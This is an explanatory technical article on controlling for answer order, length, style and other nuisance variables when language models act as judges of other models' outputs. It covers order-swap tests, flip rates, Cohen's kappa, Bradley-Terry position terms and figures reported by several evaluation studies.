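# Controlling for answer order, style and reference source when a language model judges other models' outputs

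## What an LLM judge is and what should not affect its verdict

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, pick the best of several drafts, and supply the reward signal when training a model. Human graders are slow and expensive, and an open-ended request, such as one for a travel blog post, has no answer key that a program could match. A model that reads both the request and the reply is therefore an attractive substitute. But its verdicts can shift with features unrelated to the quality of a reply, such as the order of two replies, their length, or their use of bullet points. Evaluators respond with controls, which are steps in the test procedure that measure or cancel such effects.

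Here, "judge" means the model together with its prompt, its settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is) and the parser, the code that extracts a verdict from the model's output. Changing any of these can change how the judge behaves. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, ran GPT-4 with nine prompting strategies on the same pairs of answers. On the difficult pairs, its accuracy rose from 73.1% with a bare prompt to 80.8% when the prompt listed a few general rules, such as checking first whether an answer carries out the instruction.

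Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) began the systematic study of this method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including roleplay and maths, and compared GPT-4's verdicts on models' answers with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They also named three biases. Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular position, verbosity bias is a tendency to favour the longer answer even when it is no better, and self-enhancement bias, or self-preference, is a model's tendency to favour its own output. Their data did not establish self-preference. Compared with the human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

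Most controls are still based on the remedies they tried. They judged each pair in both orders and awarded a win only when both verdicts agreed, or assigned positions at random. They also put examples of good judgments in the prompt. For maths, they had the judge solve the problem first or showed it a reference answer.

### Three judging formats

In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one candidate answer and returns a score, from 1 to 10 in MT-Bench. In pairwise comparison, it reads a question and two candidates and picks the better one or declares a tie. Reference-guided grading adds a reference answer to either format for the judge to compare the candidates against.

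The choice between pairwise comparison and single-answer grading depends partly on how many judge calls each needs. Comparing every pair of *n* models takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls per question, so 6 models need 15 and 20 models need 190, while single-answer grading needs only 6 and 20. But Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

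A pairwise prompt, cut down to its essentials, might read:

> Compare the two answers below. Consider whether each is correct and helpful. Give a short reason, then end with "Verdict: A", "Verdict: B" or "Verdict: tie".
>
> Question: A customer buys 5 novels at $20 each, 3 history books at $30 each and 2 philosophy books at $45 each. What is the total?
>
> Answer A: $115.
>
> Answer B: $295.

The correct total is $280, so both answers are wrong. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a problem with these numbers and these two answers, it correctly computed the three subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and chose B. GPT-4 had answered 280 when it was given the problem without the two answers. A reference-guided version of the prompt would add one line with the correct total.

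The parser would have kept only the letter B from that reply and discarded the faulty sum. Parsers also need a rule for replies without a usable verdict. Zheng and colleagues counted these as errors, which made up as much as 3.8% of cases for some judges. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, put them all in one extra category and noted that this makes a judge look more consistent than it is. Such choices are part of the judge and should be recorded in any evaluation.

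### What makes a variable a nuisance

A nuisance variable is a feature of the input that can change the verdict but is not part of the quality the evaluation is meant to measure. Whether a feature qualifies therefore depends on the evaluation's purpose. If the evaluation measures correctness, a correct one-line answer and a correct full-page answer deserve the same mark, and any difference due to length is error. But if the user asked for fewer than fifty words, the judge should mark the full-page answer down for failing the request. Similarly, bullet points are a nuisance variable unless the user asked for a list. Answer order is always a nuisance variable, because the evaluator, not the candidate, chooses it and it has no bearing on an answer's quality.

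The evaluator must therefore decide what to measure before calling any preference a bias. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into 45 questions for people who use judges. The user first defines the concept to be measured, then derives the criteria from it. The scores are valid only if they can be interpreted in relation to that concept.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) offers one such definition, which ranks three criteria. A judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then whether its style suits human readers. If the question asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" should beat the true statement "1+1=2", because only "Barcelona" attempts the question. Style should affect the verdict only when both answers follow the instruction and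 are correct.

Actual prompts are often less clear. The default pairwise prompt in Zheng and colleagues' study lists depth and level of detail as merits, then instructs the judge to ignore length, although more detail usually takes more words. If a judge with this prompt prefers longer answers, an evaluator cannot tell from that alone whether it disobeyed the instruction about length or followed the one about detail. The prompt also instructed the judges to disregard order, but all three models tested still changed some verdicts when the order changed. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on prompt instructions in place of procedural controls.

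### Systematic bias and repeat noise

A judge can disagree with itself even when nothing about the input has changed. This is repeat noise: same model, same prompt, same candidates in the same order, different verdict. Systematic bias pushes the verdict in one direction on every call. For a judge that gives scores, a simple model separates the two. Write the score on the *i*-th call as

*s*ᵢ = *q* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

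where *q* is the score the answer deserves, *b* is the bias that a nuisance variable adds, and *e*ᵢ is random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Average *n* independent calls and the result is *q* + *b* plus an error whose standard deviation is σ/√*n*. If σ is one point, a hundred calls bring the noise down to a tenth of a point. The bias does not depend on *n* at all. An answer that deserves a 6 and gains a point from its length will settle at 7, and extra calls only make the 7 look more precise.

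Repeating a pairwise comparison and taking the majority verdict can make the result less accurate. Suppose a judge picks the better candidate only 40% of the time when that candidate is in the second slot. The majority of five independent calls is then right with probability 0.32, and the majority of twenty-five with probability 0.15. The vote converges on the candidate the judge picks more often, which here is the wrong one. The evaluator has to change the input to expose the bias, for instance by swapping the two candidates.

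Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem either. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three small open models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, judge answers to 55 questions 100 times, varying only the random seed. They measured reliability with McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation across repeats reflects a common underlying verdict. Omega was between 0.42 and 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1, and exactly 1 at a temperature of zero, where each judge was repeating a single draw. Randomness was still a source of error at zero, because a judge whose single draw was a bad verdict would repeat it every time.

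Hosted models do not always give the same verdict twice, even at temperature zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. Seventeen of the judges evaluated the same MT-Bench items three to five times at temperature zero, with response caching off. Their test-retest reliability (a judge's agreement with itself, on a scale where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.888 to 0.992. The most repeatable judge, a small Alibaba model called Qwen 3 8B, also had the strongest position bias of all 21. Its verdicts varied so little between calls that averaging them would change almost nothing.

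### Two demands on every control

A control has to check that the verdict stays the same when only a nuisance variable changes, and that it changes when the quality of an answer changes. Stability alone is worth little, because a judge that returns "tie" for every pair is perfectly stable under any change of order, length or formatting, yet cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A judge that always picks the longer candidate would also pass an order-swap test, because swapping the answers doesn't change which one is longer.

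Zeng and colleagues reported both accuracy and the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same winner in both orders. Of their nine GPT-4 strategies, the most stable chose the same winner on 97.5% of pairs and was right 83.0% of the time. It had the model reconcile its two verdicts when they conflicted. The most accurate strategy was right 85.4% of the time but chose the same winner on only 89.8% of pairs. The difference in accuracy is small for a test of this size, but an evaluator who selected on stability alone would have chosen the strategy with the lower accuracy.

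To check that verdicts move with quality, one needs pairs in which the better answer is already known. Four test sets supply most of them:

- MT-Bench provides human preferences on open-ended questions. These are the least certain labels of the four, because people disagree about what they prefer.
- LLMBar, from Zeng and colleagues, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more polished tone. Experts agreed on the better answer 94% of the time.
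- JudgeBench has 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, one answer objectively correct and the other wrong in some subtle way. GPT-4o wrote both, which leaves few clues in the style. Tan and colleagues judge each pair in both orders and count two ties as an error, so the judge that always returns "tie" scores zero.
- *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a chosen with a rejected answer to prompts in chat, reasoning and safety. Its purpose was to test reward models, which score answers during training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced the prompts with new human-written ones, and models scored about 20 points lower on average.

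### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. Some of those matches would occur even if the judge handed out verdicts blindly. Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement one would expect if judge and humans each kept their overall proportions of A, B and tie but assigned them independently of one another. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. An invented example with 100 pairs:

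| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 34 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Human: B | 4 | 34 | 2 | 40 |
| Human: tie | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 47 | 47 | 6 | 100 |

The diagonal holds 34 + 34 + 2 = 70 matches, so *p*ₒ is 0.70. Chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.47 for A, the same for B, and 0.20 × 0.06 for ties, which adds up to 0.388. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.388) / (1 − 0.388), or 0.51. If the evaluator drops the 20 pairs that humans called ties, as many studies do, the judge matches the human label on 68 of the remaining 80, and raw agreement rises to 85%.

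Norman and colleagues report almost the same two figures for a real judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, agreed with humans on 84.9% of MT-Bench items and had a kappa of 0.511, the highest of the 21. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, accounts for only part of it. If *p*ₑ is one third, as they suppose, an agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from items that humans called ties, which the 84.9% excludes by their definition but kappa apparently includes.

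Zheng and colleagues' older figures show how much this matters. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time when only clear wins counted, and 66% of the time when ties and order-dependent verdicts counted too. The human voters agreed with each other 81% and 63% of the time, respectively. An agreement rate therefore means little unless you know how ties were counted, and it should be compared with the human agreement rate rather than with 100%.

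Kappa is also uninformative when the correct answer is always in the same position. The standard loader for running text-generating judges on RewardBench puts every chosen answer in slot A. Because the correct label is always A, *p*ₑ and *p*ₒ both equal the judge's share of A verdicts, and kappa is zero for every judge, however good. After Norman and colleagues randomised the positions, their judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. A kappa measured on one test set also does not apply to another. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and among the bottom three on JudgeBench. All of these values were collected over five weeks in the spring of 2026, using one judging prompt, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. A judge may score differently with another prompt or with its reasoning on.

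## Order swaps: measuring the effect of position

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that changing the order of two chatbots' answers could change which chatbot won a comparison. They used 80 questions and the answers of ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open model. A judge model scored both answers from 1 to 10, and the higher score won. ChatGPT, as the judge, favored the second answer. Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer, giving Vicuna 51.3% of the questions when Vicuna came first and 23.8% when it came second. The prompt included an instruction to both judges not to let order affect their judgment.

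### What an order swap measures

In an order swap, the judge compares the same pair twice, with the candidates' positions exchanged the second time. The evaluator then has to match each verdict back to a candidate, because "A" refers to one candidate in the first call and the other in the second. Without that step, a judge that picks the same candidate both times would appear to reverse its verdict on every pair.

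If ties are not allowed, a judge can do one of three things with a swapped pair. It can pick the same candidate twice, pick whichever candidate is in the first slot twice, or pick whichever is in the second slot twice. Write *f*₁ for the share of pairs on which it picks the first slot both times, and *f*₂ for the share on which it picks the second slot both times. Three measures follow:

- The flip rate is *f*₁ + *f*₂, the share of pairs for which a different candidate wins after the swap.
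- Position consistency is 1 − (*f*₁ + *f*₂), the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders.
- Position preference is *f*₁ − *f*₂. It is positive if the judge favours the first slot and negative if it favours the second.

Suppose two judges each flip on 20% of pairs. On those flipped pairs, one judge picks the first slot 19 times out of 20, and the other picks it 10 times out of 20. Their flip rates are the same, but only the first judge gives an advantage to a model whose answers always come first.

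Published measures use different scales. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, report a "preference fairness" score between −1 and 1. For pairs without ties, the score equals *f*₂ − *f*₁, so a positive score means the judge favours the second slot. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between one half and the share of verdicts that go to slot A. Without ties, this equals half the absolute difference between *f*₁ and *f*₂, and it does not show which slot the judge favours. Studies also treat ties differently. Both Wang and colleagues' "conflict rate" and Norman and colleagues' flip rate count any change of verdict, including a change from a win to a tie, so they can be higher than a flip rate that counts only changes of winner.

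### Why flips do not prove a position preference

A judge with no position preference at all can still flip on many pairs, because repeat noise also changes verdicts. A small model shows how much of a flip rate can come from each source. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which are zero when a candidate wins half the time and positive when it wins more often. Let *d* be the log-odds that a candidate beats its rival when position plays no part, and let *b* be the advantage of the first slot. Then

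log-odds of winning in the first slot = *d* + *b*

log-odds of winning in the second slot = *d* − *b*

and log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). Take a slightly better candidate, with *d* = 0.4, and compare a judge that favours the first slot (*b* = 0.8) with one that has no preference (*b* = 0). Each call is independent of the others.

| | *b* = 0.8 | *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
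| Better candidate wins when first | 77% | 60% |
| Better candidate wins when second | 40% | 60% |
| Judge picks the first slot both times (*f*₁) | 46% | 24% |
| Judge picks the second slot both times (*f*₂) | 9% | 24% |
| Flip rate | 55% | 48% |
| Disagreement between two calls in the same order | 42% | 48% |

The flip rates are only seven points apart, although one judge has a strong position preference and the other has none. The unbiased judge's verdict changes on 48% of pairs whether or not the answers are swapped, so the swap does not add to its flip rate. An evaluator who saw only the 48% measured after the swap might well blame position.

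Comparing the flip rate with the disagreement between same-order repeats therefore shows how much of the flip rate is due to position. If the better candidate wins with probability *p*₁ in the first slot and *p*₂ in the second, the flip rate exceeds the average same-order disagreement by exactly (*p*₁ − *p*₂)². For the biased judge, that is 0.37², or about 13 points, the gap between 55% and 42%. Judging each pair twice in each order takes four calls and gives both rates.

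The direction of the flips is more informative still. In this model, the ratio *f*₁/*f*₂ equals *e*²ᵇ, and *d* cancels out. The evaluator can therefore estimate the position effect without knowing which candidate is better:

*b* = ½ ln(*f*₁/*f*₂)

The figures in the table give ½ ln(0.46/0.09), or about 0.8. The formula assumes that *b* is the same for every pair. If a judge favours the first slot on coding questions and the second on essays, the two biases can cancel, and then the flip rate will exceed the repeat rate while *f*₁ and *f*₂ stay close together. Breaking the results down by task would show this.

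When a judge flips on only a few pairs, an uneven split between the slots may be due to chance. If the judge has no position preference, each flip is like a fair coin toss between the two slots. In ten flips, eight or more would favour the same slot about 11% of the time.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for ties to the same model and uses it to combine human and LLM verdicts. It also proves that an evaluator who uses only one order cannot separate *d* from *b*. If a candidate always comes first and wins 77% of its comparisons, its log-odds of 1.2 could come from quality, position, or any mixture of the two.

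### The test with two identical answers

One way to make *d* known is to put the same answer in both slots, which sets it to zero. Any consistent preference for one slot must then come from position. A judge with *b* = 0.8 would choose the first copy 69% of the time. The test needs no human labels and only one call per item, since swapping identical texts changes nothing. With 100 independent items, the standard error of the share of first-copy choices is about five percentage points, so 69% would be clearly distinguishable from 50%.

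A test with identical answers can miss a position preference because "tie" is the correct verdict. A judge that recognizes the copy and returns a tie will pass, even if it favours one slot when the answers differ. The evaluator can forbid ties to force a choice, but that changes the prompt, and the result may not hold for the prompt used in the real evaluation. Position is also most likely to decide the verdict when the answers are identical, so the test can show that a judge has a preference, but only swaps on real pairs can show how often that preference changes the winner.

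### Results from 21 judges

Norman and colleagues' study is the widest recent survey of position effects. Its position-bias figures come from MT-Bench, on which all 21 judges saw each of 2,391 comparisons in both orders. The figures run from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. For 17 of the judges, there are also flip rates on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose pairs consist of a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. A selection:

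| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
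| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

A flip rate should be read alongside a repeat rate, because some flips may come from noise between runs rather than from the swap. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B and Minimax M2.7 both flip on about 18% of pairs. A single Qwen run matches the model's majority verdict 99.5% of the time, which implies that two runs on the same input disagree on only about 1% of items, so almost all of its flips must come from the swap. A single Minimax run matches the majority 94.3% of the time, which implies that two runs disagree on about 11% of items. Repeat noise could account for more than half of Minimax's flips, and its low position-bias figure suggests that the rest do not strongly favour one slot. Averaging more calls would therefore help with Minimax.

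The position-bias figures are harder to interpret. Without ties, a judge's position bias cannot exceed half its flip rate, because only flipped pairs can move the share of slot-A verdicts away from one half. Qwen's limit would then be about 0.095, but its reported figure is 0.192, and eight more of the 17 judges also exceed their limits. The paper does not explain why, but ties may count in the total. If so, a judge that called 20% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between the slots would pick slot A 40% of the time and score 0.10 without any position preference. The measure also has no sign, so it does not show whether Qwen favours the first slot or the second. Qwen's flip rate and repeatability are stronger evidence that order affects its verdicts.

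Norman and colleagues limited the models' reasoning partly because long reasoning can use up the output budget before the verdict appears. Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed 128 tokens of reasoning, or roughly a hundred words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed none, so the difference between their scores of 0.002 and 0.125 may not be due to the models alone. The researchers had also predicted that three models designed for reasoning would have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. Because these models ran with their reasoning switched off, the results are weak evidence on whether reasoning reduces position effects.

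### Close answers and hard questions

The average flip rate of the 17 judges rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. Based on the per-judge values, the rate rose by at least 50% for ten judges, although the count given in the paper's text is seven out of sixteen. The rate tripled for GPT-4o-mini and more than tripled for Llama 3.3 70B. It fell for four judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

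The log-odds model offers a likely reason, which is that position matters most when the judge detects little difference in quality between the answers. With the position bias *b* fixed at 0.8, a judge flips on 57% of pairs when the perceived difference *d* is zero but on only 12% when *d* is 3, because a large difference usually outweighs the bias. If a judge misses the error in a wrong answer, that answer will look similar to the correct one, and position will matter more. Judges vary in how well they detect such errors. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct label on about 96% of items with a clear label, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B matched it on about 67%.

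Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they changed the opponent. GPT-4's verdicts conflicted on 46.3% of questions when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 5% when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, which lost 92.5% of the time in either position. ChatGPT was a more biased judge, and 52.5% of its verdicts on Vicuna and Alpaca conflicted despite the clear difference between the models.

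Shi and colleagues studied this relation on a larger scale, with 15 judges and more than 100,000 verdicts. They paired the answers of about 40 models with those of a fixed baseline and measured each quality gap by how far the model's overall win rate was from 50%. Judges were more consistent when the gap was large, and answer length had very little effect on position bias.

But part of that relation is built into the measure. Shi and colleagues calculated the win rates from the same verdicts whose consistency they wanted to explain, and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. If a judge is inconsistent on 60 of 100 questions, those 60 give each model 30 wins, so the win rate must lie between 30% and 70% even if one model is far better. A small gap makes inconsistency more likely, but inconsistency also shrinks the measured gap. A cleaner test would measure the gap using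 human labels or the answers' known correctness. The JudgeBench results come closer to this, since their labels do not depend on the judge, but the two test sets differ in more than difficulty.

The flip rate depends on the quality gap between the two answers, so an order-swap test should use pairs about as close as those the evaluation will compare. Easy pairs, such as a strong model's answer against a weak one's, will give a reassuringly low flip rate that may not hold when the evaluation compares two versions of the same model, whose answers are close.

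Longer lists of candidates make consistent judging harder. Shi and colleagues also asked four judges to pick the best of three answers, rotating the list so that each answer appeared once in every position. GPT-4o picked the same winner in every rotation for 68% of the lists, compared with 76% consistency on pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so for 34%, compared with 70% on pairs. Some decline is expected because a judge that chose at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but on only one in nine lists of three.

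### Bias figures from other prompts and tasks

A judge's position preference can change direction from one task to another. Besides MT-Bench, Shi and colleagues tested their judges on DevBench, a benchmark of software-development tasks. Gemini 1.0 Pro clearly favoured the second slot on MT-Bench (a preference-fairness score of 0.30) but leaned slightly towards the first on DevBench (−0.05). Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost no preference (0.01) to a score of 0.22. Claude 3 Haiku changed the most. Its score rose from 0.18 to 0.75 while its position consistency fell from 0.57 to 0.23, so on DevBench it chose the second slot almost every time its verdicts conflicted. The two benchmarks use different prompts as well as different tasks, so either could explain the changes.

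Random variation between calls doesn't fully explain these shifts. Most of the judges repeated their most frequent choice at least 85% of the time over three identical calls at temperature 1, although Shi and colleagues measured this on a small subset of the questions. Their results also show that a high position consistency can be misleading when many replies can't be parsed. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest position consistency of all 15 judges on DevBench, at 0.92, but 96% of its replies there were unusable.

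GPT-4o-mini seems to favour opposite positions in two studies from 2026. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had it judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The majority verdict was "A" for 21 of the 29 pairs, which would be unlikely if both verdicts were equally probable (*p* = 0.024). Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first position.

The design does not support so firm a conclusion. Yagubyan describes the order as randomised but does not compare results between the two orders. Response A was always GPT-4o-mini's own answer, and Response B came from the larger GPT-4o. On ten questions, the judge returned "A" in all 50 trials. If "A" means the first slot, the judge ignored the content on those questions. If it means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the judge chose that answer wherever it appeared and showed no position preference. When the judges scored each answer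 separately, the two sets received 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. This makes a large difference in quality less likely but does not rule out self-preference, which Yagubyan acknowledges could explain part of the result.

The study also uses "flip rate" to mean the share of repeated trials that depart from the majority verdict. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 13.3%, falling to 2.8% at temperature zero. These figures are not comparable with the flip rates above.

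Zhang and colleagues made pairs from SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, and had three judges compare each pair in both orders at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini picked the second slot both times on 273 pairs and the first slot both times on 27. The short formula gives *b* = ½ ln(27/273), or about −1.16. Their full model, which also accounts for human labels and ties, gives −0.57 on a scale that halves the effect, so the two estimates agree closely. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot on this task, and the evidence for this is much stronger than Yagubyan's evidence for a first-slot preference.

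Two studies that swapped the order got very different results for Claude Haiku 4.5. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it chose the second slot both times on 794 pairs and the first slot both times on only one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a flip rate of only 12.3% and a position bias of 0.041. Both studies used temperature zero, but Zhang and colleagues had the model compare summaries and answer with a single letter, while Norman and colleagues used chat answers and a different prompt. The results do not show which of these differences mattered.

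Small changes to the prompt's wording can also change verdicts. Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing what it asked for and tested both versions on ten questions with two judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. With 20 trials per version, some of those changes may be noise on close questions, but a position effect measured with one prompt still may not hold for another.

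A position-bias figure is therefore specific to the judge, its prompt and settings, and the kind of task. Using one from a different setup as a correction is risky. An evaluator who believed that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot by 0.8, and adjusted for that on a task where it favoured the second by 1.16, would increase the error from 1.16 to 1.96. It is safer to swap pairs from the planned evaluation, using the final prompt, and to report *f*₁ and *f*₂ separately along with the number of pairs. This need not take many pairs. If a judge flips on 20% of 300 pairs, there are 60 flips, and a split of 39 to 21 between the slots would be hard to attribute to chance.

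## Combining the verdicts from both orders

Once an evaluator knows that order affects a judge, the final scores need a rule that keeps position from favouring either candidate. There are four common choices:

- Random order: judge each pair once and choose the order at random.
- Averaging: judge each pair in both orders and average the two results.
- Tie on disagreement: judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie unless both verdicts name the same winner.
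- Position term: fit a statistical model that estimates the position effect and removes it.

These rules can produce very different numbers from the same judge. In the earlier example, one candidate is slightly better (*d* = 0.4) and the judge favours the first slot (*b* = 0.8). Without the position effect, this judge would choose the better candidate 59.9% of the time.

| Rule | Calls per pair | Better candidate's score | Main assumption |
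|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 58.5% | The order really is random for each pair |
| Averaging | 2 | 58.5% | Both calls return a usable verdict |
| Tie on disagreement, ties left out | 2 | 69.0% | The tied pairs resemble the others |
| Tie on disagreement, ties scored as losses | 2 | 30.8% | Every tie is an error |
| Position term | 1 or more | 59.9% | The position effect adds to the log-odds and is the same for every pair |

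### Random order and averaging

With a random order, the better candidate wins 76.9% of comparisons when it comes first and 40.1% when it comes second. Each order occurs half the time, so its expected score is the mean, 58.5%. Position still affects individual verdicts, but over many pairs it favours neither candidate. This rule needs the least compute, but the evaluator cannot tell which verdicts would have changed in the other order. That matters when verdicts are used individually, such as to choose which answer to train a model on.

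Averaging gives a candidate one point for winning in both orders and half a point for winning in one. The expected score is again 58.5%, but with less random error, because each candidate appears equally often in each position. For 300 pairs like the one in the example, the standard error falls from 2.8 percentage points to 1.9. However, averaging doubles the number of judge calls to 600, and an evaluator with more questions could use those calls to judge 600 different pairs once each, for a standard error of 2.0. If the candidates' chances of winning vary widely from question to question, judging more pairs is the better choice.

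Both rules pull scores towards 50%. In the example, the position effect raises the better candidate's chance by 17 points when it comes first and lowers it by 20 when it comes second, so the two shifts do not quite cancel. With *b* = 2, the averaged score would drop to 54.2%. The better candidate would still come out ahead, since the average exceeds 50% whenever *d* is positive.

Some judges also report how much better the winner is, and averaging the two verdicts can take that margin into account. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark, codes each verdict from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring the same candidate in both orders. The sign of the combined score gives a win, a tie or a loss. If the combined score is the sum of the two numbers, a strong win in one order outweighs a narrow loss in the other. A prompt with an unusable verdict in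 either order drops out of the comparison, so if a judge's replies often fail to parse, its scores are based on fewer, and perhaps easier, prompts.

### Tie on disagreement

As before, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the better candidate's chances of winning in the first and second slots. If the two calls are independent, the better candidate wins both with probability *p*₁*p*₂, or 30.8% in the example. Its rival wins both with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), or 13.9%. The remaining 55.3% of pairs become ties, which is the flip rate found earlier.

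Among the decided pairs, the odds in favour of the better candidate are

[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] × [*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)] = *e*ᵈ⁺ᵇ × *e*ᵈ⁻ᵇ = *e*²ᵈ

The position effect *b* cancels, which is the main advantage of the rule. But the rule also exaggerates the judge's preference between the candidates. It gives odds of *e*²ᵈ, while a judge without a position preference would give *e*ᵈ. In the example, *e*⁰·⁸ is about 2.23, so the better candidate wins 2.23 / 3.23 of the decided pairs, or 69.0%.

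The exaggeration comes from requiring a candidate to win twice, and a noisy judge with no position bias (*b* = 0) would produce the same 69%. An evaluator can undo it by halving the log-odds, which gives ½ ln(0.308 / 0.139) = 0.4, the original *d*. The number of ties does depend on *b*. With *b* = 2, the better candidate would still win 69% of the decided pairs, but 78% of all pairs would be ties, so the 69% would be based on far fewer verdicts.

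This derivation assumes that the calls are independent and that the position effect adds to the log-odds, but either assumption may fail. A judge that always returns the same verdict for the same input, and has no position preference, will pick the same winner in both orders every time. Combining its verdicts produces no ties and does not exaggerate its preference, so halving the log-odds would understate that preference. Repeating calls in the same order shows how far a particular judge is from this case.

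With the same judge and the same two models, the "win rate" could therefore be 69% in a report that leaves out ties and 58.5% in one that averages the verdicts from both orders.

### Fitting a position term

The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a strength *s*, and the log-odds that *i* beats *j* are *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ. With strengths of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, the strongest model beats the middle one 59.9% of the time and the weakest one 73.1% of the time. A position term adds one more number:

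log-odds that the first-slot model wins = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b*

where *i* is in the first slot. Davidson and Beaver's 1977 work on order effects within pairs is the classical source for this extension. In practice, it is a logistic regression. Each verdict is one row of data, with a 1 for the model in the first slot, a −1 for the model in the second, and a constant whose coefficient is *b*. In the example, the log-odds are 1.2 in one order and −0.4 in the other. Half their sum is 0.4, which is *d*, and half their difference is 0.8, which is *b*. Setting *b* to zero then gives the unbiased 59.9%.

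Judging a single pair of answers in both orders gives two verdicts rather than two probabilities, so the fit has to pool many pairs. Not every pair has to be judged in both orders, as long as the models appear in both slots across the data.

The model in Zhang and colleagues' paper also handles ties. It makes the probabilities of A, tie and B proportional to *e*^θ, *e*^τ and *e*^−θ, then adds the position effect to θ in one order and subtracts it in the other. The tie term τ cancels from the ratio of A to B, so a judge's tendency to call ties does not distort the estimate of its position effect. But the prompt has to allow ties. If a judge must name a winner and picks A 60% of the time, it might have split its verdicts 60 to 40 even with ties allowed, or it might have picked A 30% of the time, B 20% and a tie 50%. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish these cases.

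The model's main weakness is its assumption that *b* is the same for every pair. If an evaluation mixes tasks, the model needs a separate *b* for each task and enough pairs to estimate them all. Averaging the verdicts from both orders is less exact than a well-fitted model, but it relies on fewer assumptions.

### Why swaps seem to hurt on LLMBar

Soumik (2026), whose paper shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Shi and colleagues' study, tested order swaps by running five judges with nine strategies. These included a bare prompt, an order swap that counts disagreement as a tie, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and several combinations. The test items included 400 MT-Bench pairs, labelled with human preferences, and 200 LLMBar items, on which one answer is better by design. The figures below are the shares of verdicts that exactly matched the label.

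| Judge | MT-Bench, one call | MT-Bench, swap | LLMBar, one call | LLMBar, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
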